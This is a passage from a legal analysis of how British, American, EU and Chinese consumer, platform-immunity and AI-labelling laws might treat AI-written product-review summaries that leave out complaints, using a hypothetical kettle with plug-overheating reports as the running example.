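The CMA can decide for itself whether a business has broken consumer law, without going to court, and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In March 2026 it opened its first five cases about reviews under these powers, according to the CMA's *Fake and misleading reviews*:

| Company | What the CMA is investigating |
|---|---|
| Autotrader, a car sales site | Whether some one-star reviews were unpublished and left out of star ratings |
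| Feefo, which moderated those reviews | The same |
| Just Eat, a food delivery site | Whether its system inflated some star ratings |
| Dignity, a funeral company | Whether it asked staff to write positive reviews |
| Pasta Evangelists, a food company | Whether it gave undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews |

The Autotrader and Feefo cases are the most relevant to summaries, because they concern missing complaints and involve both a publisher and its supplier. The CMA's official case page, *Feefo* (2026), stresses that the regulator has made no finding. Law firm A&O Shearman's *CMA Targets Fake Online Reviews In Expanding Consumer Enforcement Programme* (2026) advises businesses not to rely on outsourced moderation as a defence, since each remains responsible for what it publishes.

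All five cases were still open in mid-October, when Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, promised an update in the coming months. By then, the CMA had settled seven of the eight online pricing cases it had opened in November 2025. Even if the CMA finds against Autotrader or Just Eat, operators will have to guess how it would treat a summary that leaves every review on the page.

Informal pressure may work faster. The CMA checked more than 100 review publishers and sent advisory letters to 54 of them, and 90% of those made changes.

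### The American test of deception

The United States has no rule aimed at summaries, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would probably have to use its general power to act against deceptive practices. The FTC (1983) set out a three-part test:

1. There is a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. Consumers who are misled are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
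3. The point is *material*, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

The FTC (2016) restated this test in a policy on adverts that don't look like adverts. The policy would matter if a brand paid for more favorable wording in a summary box that began "Customers say".

The third part of the test, materiality, counts most against the praise-only kettle summary. The Commission treats omissions as material if they significantly involve safety, so it wouldn't need a survey to show that buyers care about an overheating plug. Information about a product's performance or quality is also likely to be material, which would help show that omitting the noise and lid problems was material too.

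The truth of each sentence is no defence, because the FTC looks at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". The reviews below the summary would not necessarily be a defence either. The FTC notes in its 1983 statement that accurate text may not correct a misleading headline, since reasonable people may read only the headline.

The operator's best defence is on the first part. The FTC accepts that some omissions aren't deceptive, even when the missing information would have helped consumers. The agency would have to argue that the summary gives shoppers a false belief, for example that buyers report no serious problems with the kettle. The operator would reply that nobody expects two sentences to mention everything. A survey could help settle this by showing people the summary and asking what complaints they would expect to find in the reviews.

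### Why the FTC's reviews rule doesn't fit

In August 2024, the FTC issued a specific rule on reviews, the *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*. A business that breaks it can face civil penalties if it knew, or can fairly be taken to have known, what it was doing. A first breach of the general ban on deception more often leads to an order to stop.

The rule, in force since October 2024, forbids a business from presenting the reviews on its site as most or all of those it received when it is suppressing some because they are negative. But a review counts as suppressed only if the site doesn't let people read it at all. All 1,000 kettle reviews are still on the page, so the shop hasn't suppressed any.

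The definitions create further problems. A "consumer review" is an evaluation that a consumer, or someone posing as one, has submitted, so a summary that comes from the shop may not count as one. The part about suppression also covers only products the business itself sells, so a marketplace that hosts other companies' kettles could fall outside it.

An enforcer might instead call the summary a "consumer testimonial", a promotional message that people are likely to take as a customer's opinion. That definition fits a "Customers say" box a little better. But the rule bans testimonials that misrepresent the experience of the person giving them, and the praise in our summary is real.

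The rule therefore probably doesn't cover selective framing. The FTC's non-binding Endorsement Guides come closer, since they say advertisers shouldn't handle reviews in ways that distort what consumers think of their products. The Commission has also used its general power to pursue businesses for hiding reviews. In 2022, the clothing retailer Fashion Nova agreed to pay $4.2 million to settle allegations that it had blocked reviews of fewer than four stars, which customers couldn't have found by scrolling down.

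### Are inflated summaries deceptive?

Quan and Shen argue that Tripadvisor's summaries may meet the three-part test. In their view, the summaries are likely to mislead because they sound more positive than the reviews, especially for poor hotels. They cite two figures to show that reasonable consumers rely on such texts and that the texts matter to their decisions: up to 98% of consumers read reviews before buying, and 58% of American adults refer to AI summaries when they search online.

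Slides prepared for an FTC conference propose that the FTC investigate summaries across different sites, apply its test to "algorithmic framing" and write guidelines on transparency. They also warn that disclosure alone may not be enough. These proposals are not the FTC's position.

The argument has gaps at each stage. The estimate of the inflation depends on a program that gives higher scores to texts covering more good points. An average difference in tone doesn't show that a traveller came to believe anything false about a particular hotel. The 58% figure is about search summaries in general, and people can consult a summary without being misled by it.

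A case would be stronger if it began with a particular omission. For example, the FTC could take a hotel where many guests reported food poisoning, show that the summary praised the hotel's cleanliness but left out those reports, and survey travellers about what they concluded from the summary. Quan and Shen's research could help the FTC decide which hotels to examine first.

### Is a site immune for what its model writes?

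A platform might also claim immunity under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law. Section 230 stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information somebody else provided, but it doesn't protect content the site helped to create or develop. It may therefore not cover the kettle summary, which the site's own model generated from buyers' reviews.

The platform has some reasonable arguments. The law's definitions cover software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and a summary is a kind of digest. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Yelp hadn't become the author of users' opinions by turning them into a star rating. Courts have also long protected a site's decisions about which user posts to display.

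However, a star rating comes from a fixed calculation, whereas a language model chooses facts and writes new sentences about them. In a 2008 case about Roommates.com, the same appeals court held that a site loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. None of the kettle's reviewers misled anyone, so if the summary is deceptive, it is because of how the site selected and worded their opinions.

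This second argument seems stronger, particularly if the operator told its model to make products appealing. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have said they don't think it protects text from generative AI. Their opinion doesn't bind a judge, though, and no court appears to have decided the question for a summary of product reviews.

### The European Union

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is the model for Britain's general rules, so the result for the kettle is much the same under EU law. A true statement can mislead through its presentation, and a trader mustn't omit information that the average consumer needs. Courts again consider the space available and whether the trader provided the information elsewhere.

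The directive's rules on reviews are narrower than Britain's. A site that shows reviews must explain whether and how it checks that they come from real customers. Traders also must not misrepresent consumer reviews to promote products, and the lawmakers gave the example of publishing only positive reviews and deleting negative ones. The directive has no separate category for review information, so a court would have to decide whether a summary can misrepresent reviews that are still on the page. It could well decide that it can, since the shop is telling readers what those reviews contain, but no court appears to have done so.

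EU product-safety law protects official warnings better than it protects buyers' reports. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, an online offer must clearly show any warning that the law requires on the product, its packaging or its instructions. If the law requires a warning that a toy isn't suitable for children under three, the seller must include it in the offer, even if a model wrote a more appealing description without it.

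This duty applies to the offer as a whole, so the AI summary can omit the warning if the warning appears clearly elsewhere on the page. The duty doesn't cover the five plug reports because they aren't official warnings. They may still matter to the manufacturer and the marketplace, which have separate duties to deal with dangerous products and report accidents to the authorities.

### What the labelling laws require

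The EU's AI Act mainly addresses where a text comes from. Chatbots must disclose that they are AI unless this is obvious, and providers of text-generating systems must mark the output in a form that other software can detect. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In a deal that May, EU negotiators gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, so both duties should now apply.

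The Act also requires a visible notice on AI-written text, but only if the text informs the public "on matters of public interest" and no person has taken editorial responsibility for it. A kettle summary is unlikely to qualify, though a summary about a widespread safety defect might.

China goes further on labels. Since September 2025, it has required both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data on many kinds of AI-generated content, including text. Its E-Commerce Law also forbids platforms from deleting buyers' reviews.

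The selectively framed kettle summary could comply with all these labelling rules without mentioning the plug. Labels may even make things worse, since in the car-sales experiment a labelled summary sold more cars when it left out the weaknesses.

One part of the AI Act does concern content, and bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way likely to cause significant harm. A shop that deliberately trained its summariser to hide fire hazards might break this ban, but one that hid complaints about noise almost certainly wouldn't, because the harm is too small.

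### Marketplace, seller or model maker

On a large marketplace, the product's seller, the marketplace that publishes the summary and the supplier of the language model may be three different companies. The marketplace is the most likely to be answerable for the summary, because it chose the reviews, the model's instructions and where the summary appears on the page. In Britain, the law also covers companies that promote somebody else's product, so the marketplace can't use that as a defence.

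The seller is usually not responsible for a summary that it didn't write and can't edit, unless it buys fake reviews, supplies a misleading description or repeats the summary in its own advertising. The British code for non-broadcast adverts now forbids advertisers to publish review information in a misleading way. The Committee of Advertising Practice, which writes the code, notes that no rulings have directly tested the new wording yet. But in 2020 the authority that applies the code ruled against The Skinny Food Co for not publishing a negative review, because the review was relevant and inoffensive.

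A company that supplies a general-purpose model is further removed from the summary, but British law forbids offering traders a service for publishing review information in a misleading way, or for facilitating this. A firm that advertised a summariser as a way to bury complaints could fall under that ban. A supplier seems much less likely to do so merely because a shop gave its model slanted instructions.

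In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that could write detailed fake reviews, but it set the order aside in December 2025. The present Commission is therefore less likely to pursue a model maker for summaries that the maker's customers publish.

The British Act lets individual buyers claim for misleading actions but not for misleading omissions, under a scheme whose details ministers set by regulation. A buyer who wants their money back would therefore have to argue that the kettle summary as a whole was deceptive, not just that it left out the plug. These claims are mainly against the company that sold the product or, in some cases, the manufacturer. On a plain reading, someone who bought the kettle from an outside seller would have no claim under the scheme against the marketplace that wrote the summary. EU law requires remedies for consumers harmed by any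 unfair commercial practice, including misleading omissions.

If the plug starts a fire, the buyer may have a separate claim against the kettle's manufacturer for a defective product, which need not depend on the summary.

### Does it matter whether the slant was deliberate?

A shop can break the law with a slanted summary even if the slant was accidental, because neither the British ban nor the American test requires proof that the shop meant to mislead.

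What a seller knew can still affect the outcome. The FTC presumes that an omission is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary buyer would need the information. In Britain, a shop whose slant was accidental could try to show that it took reasonable steps to prevent misleading summaries, such as checking summaries of many products for missing complaints. This would help against a claim that it breached its duty to take those steps, but might not help against the separate ban on publishing misleading information, whose wording includes no such steps.

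A shop is in a worse position if it notices an accidental slant and leaves it alone because sales are good. In its advice on AI agents, the CMA warns that a business may break the law if it doesn't act quickly once it finds a problem.

The same advice recommends using A/B tests, which show different versions to different customers, to check how an agent performs. A shop that judges the versions only by sales could drop the warning about the plug without anyone deciding to hide it. But the shop's records would show that it had written a summary with the warning and then replaced it with one that sold more kettles.
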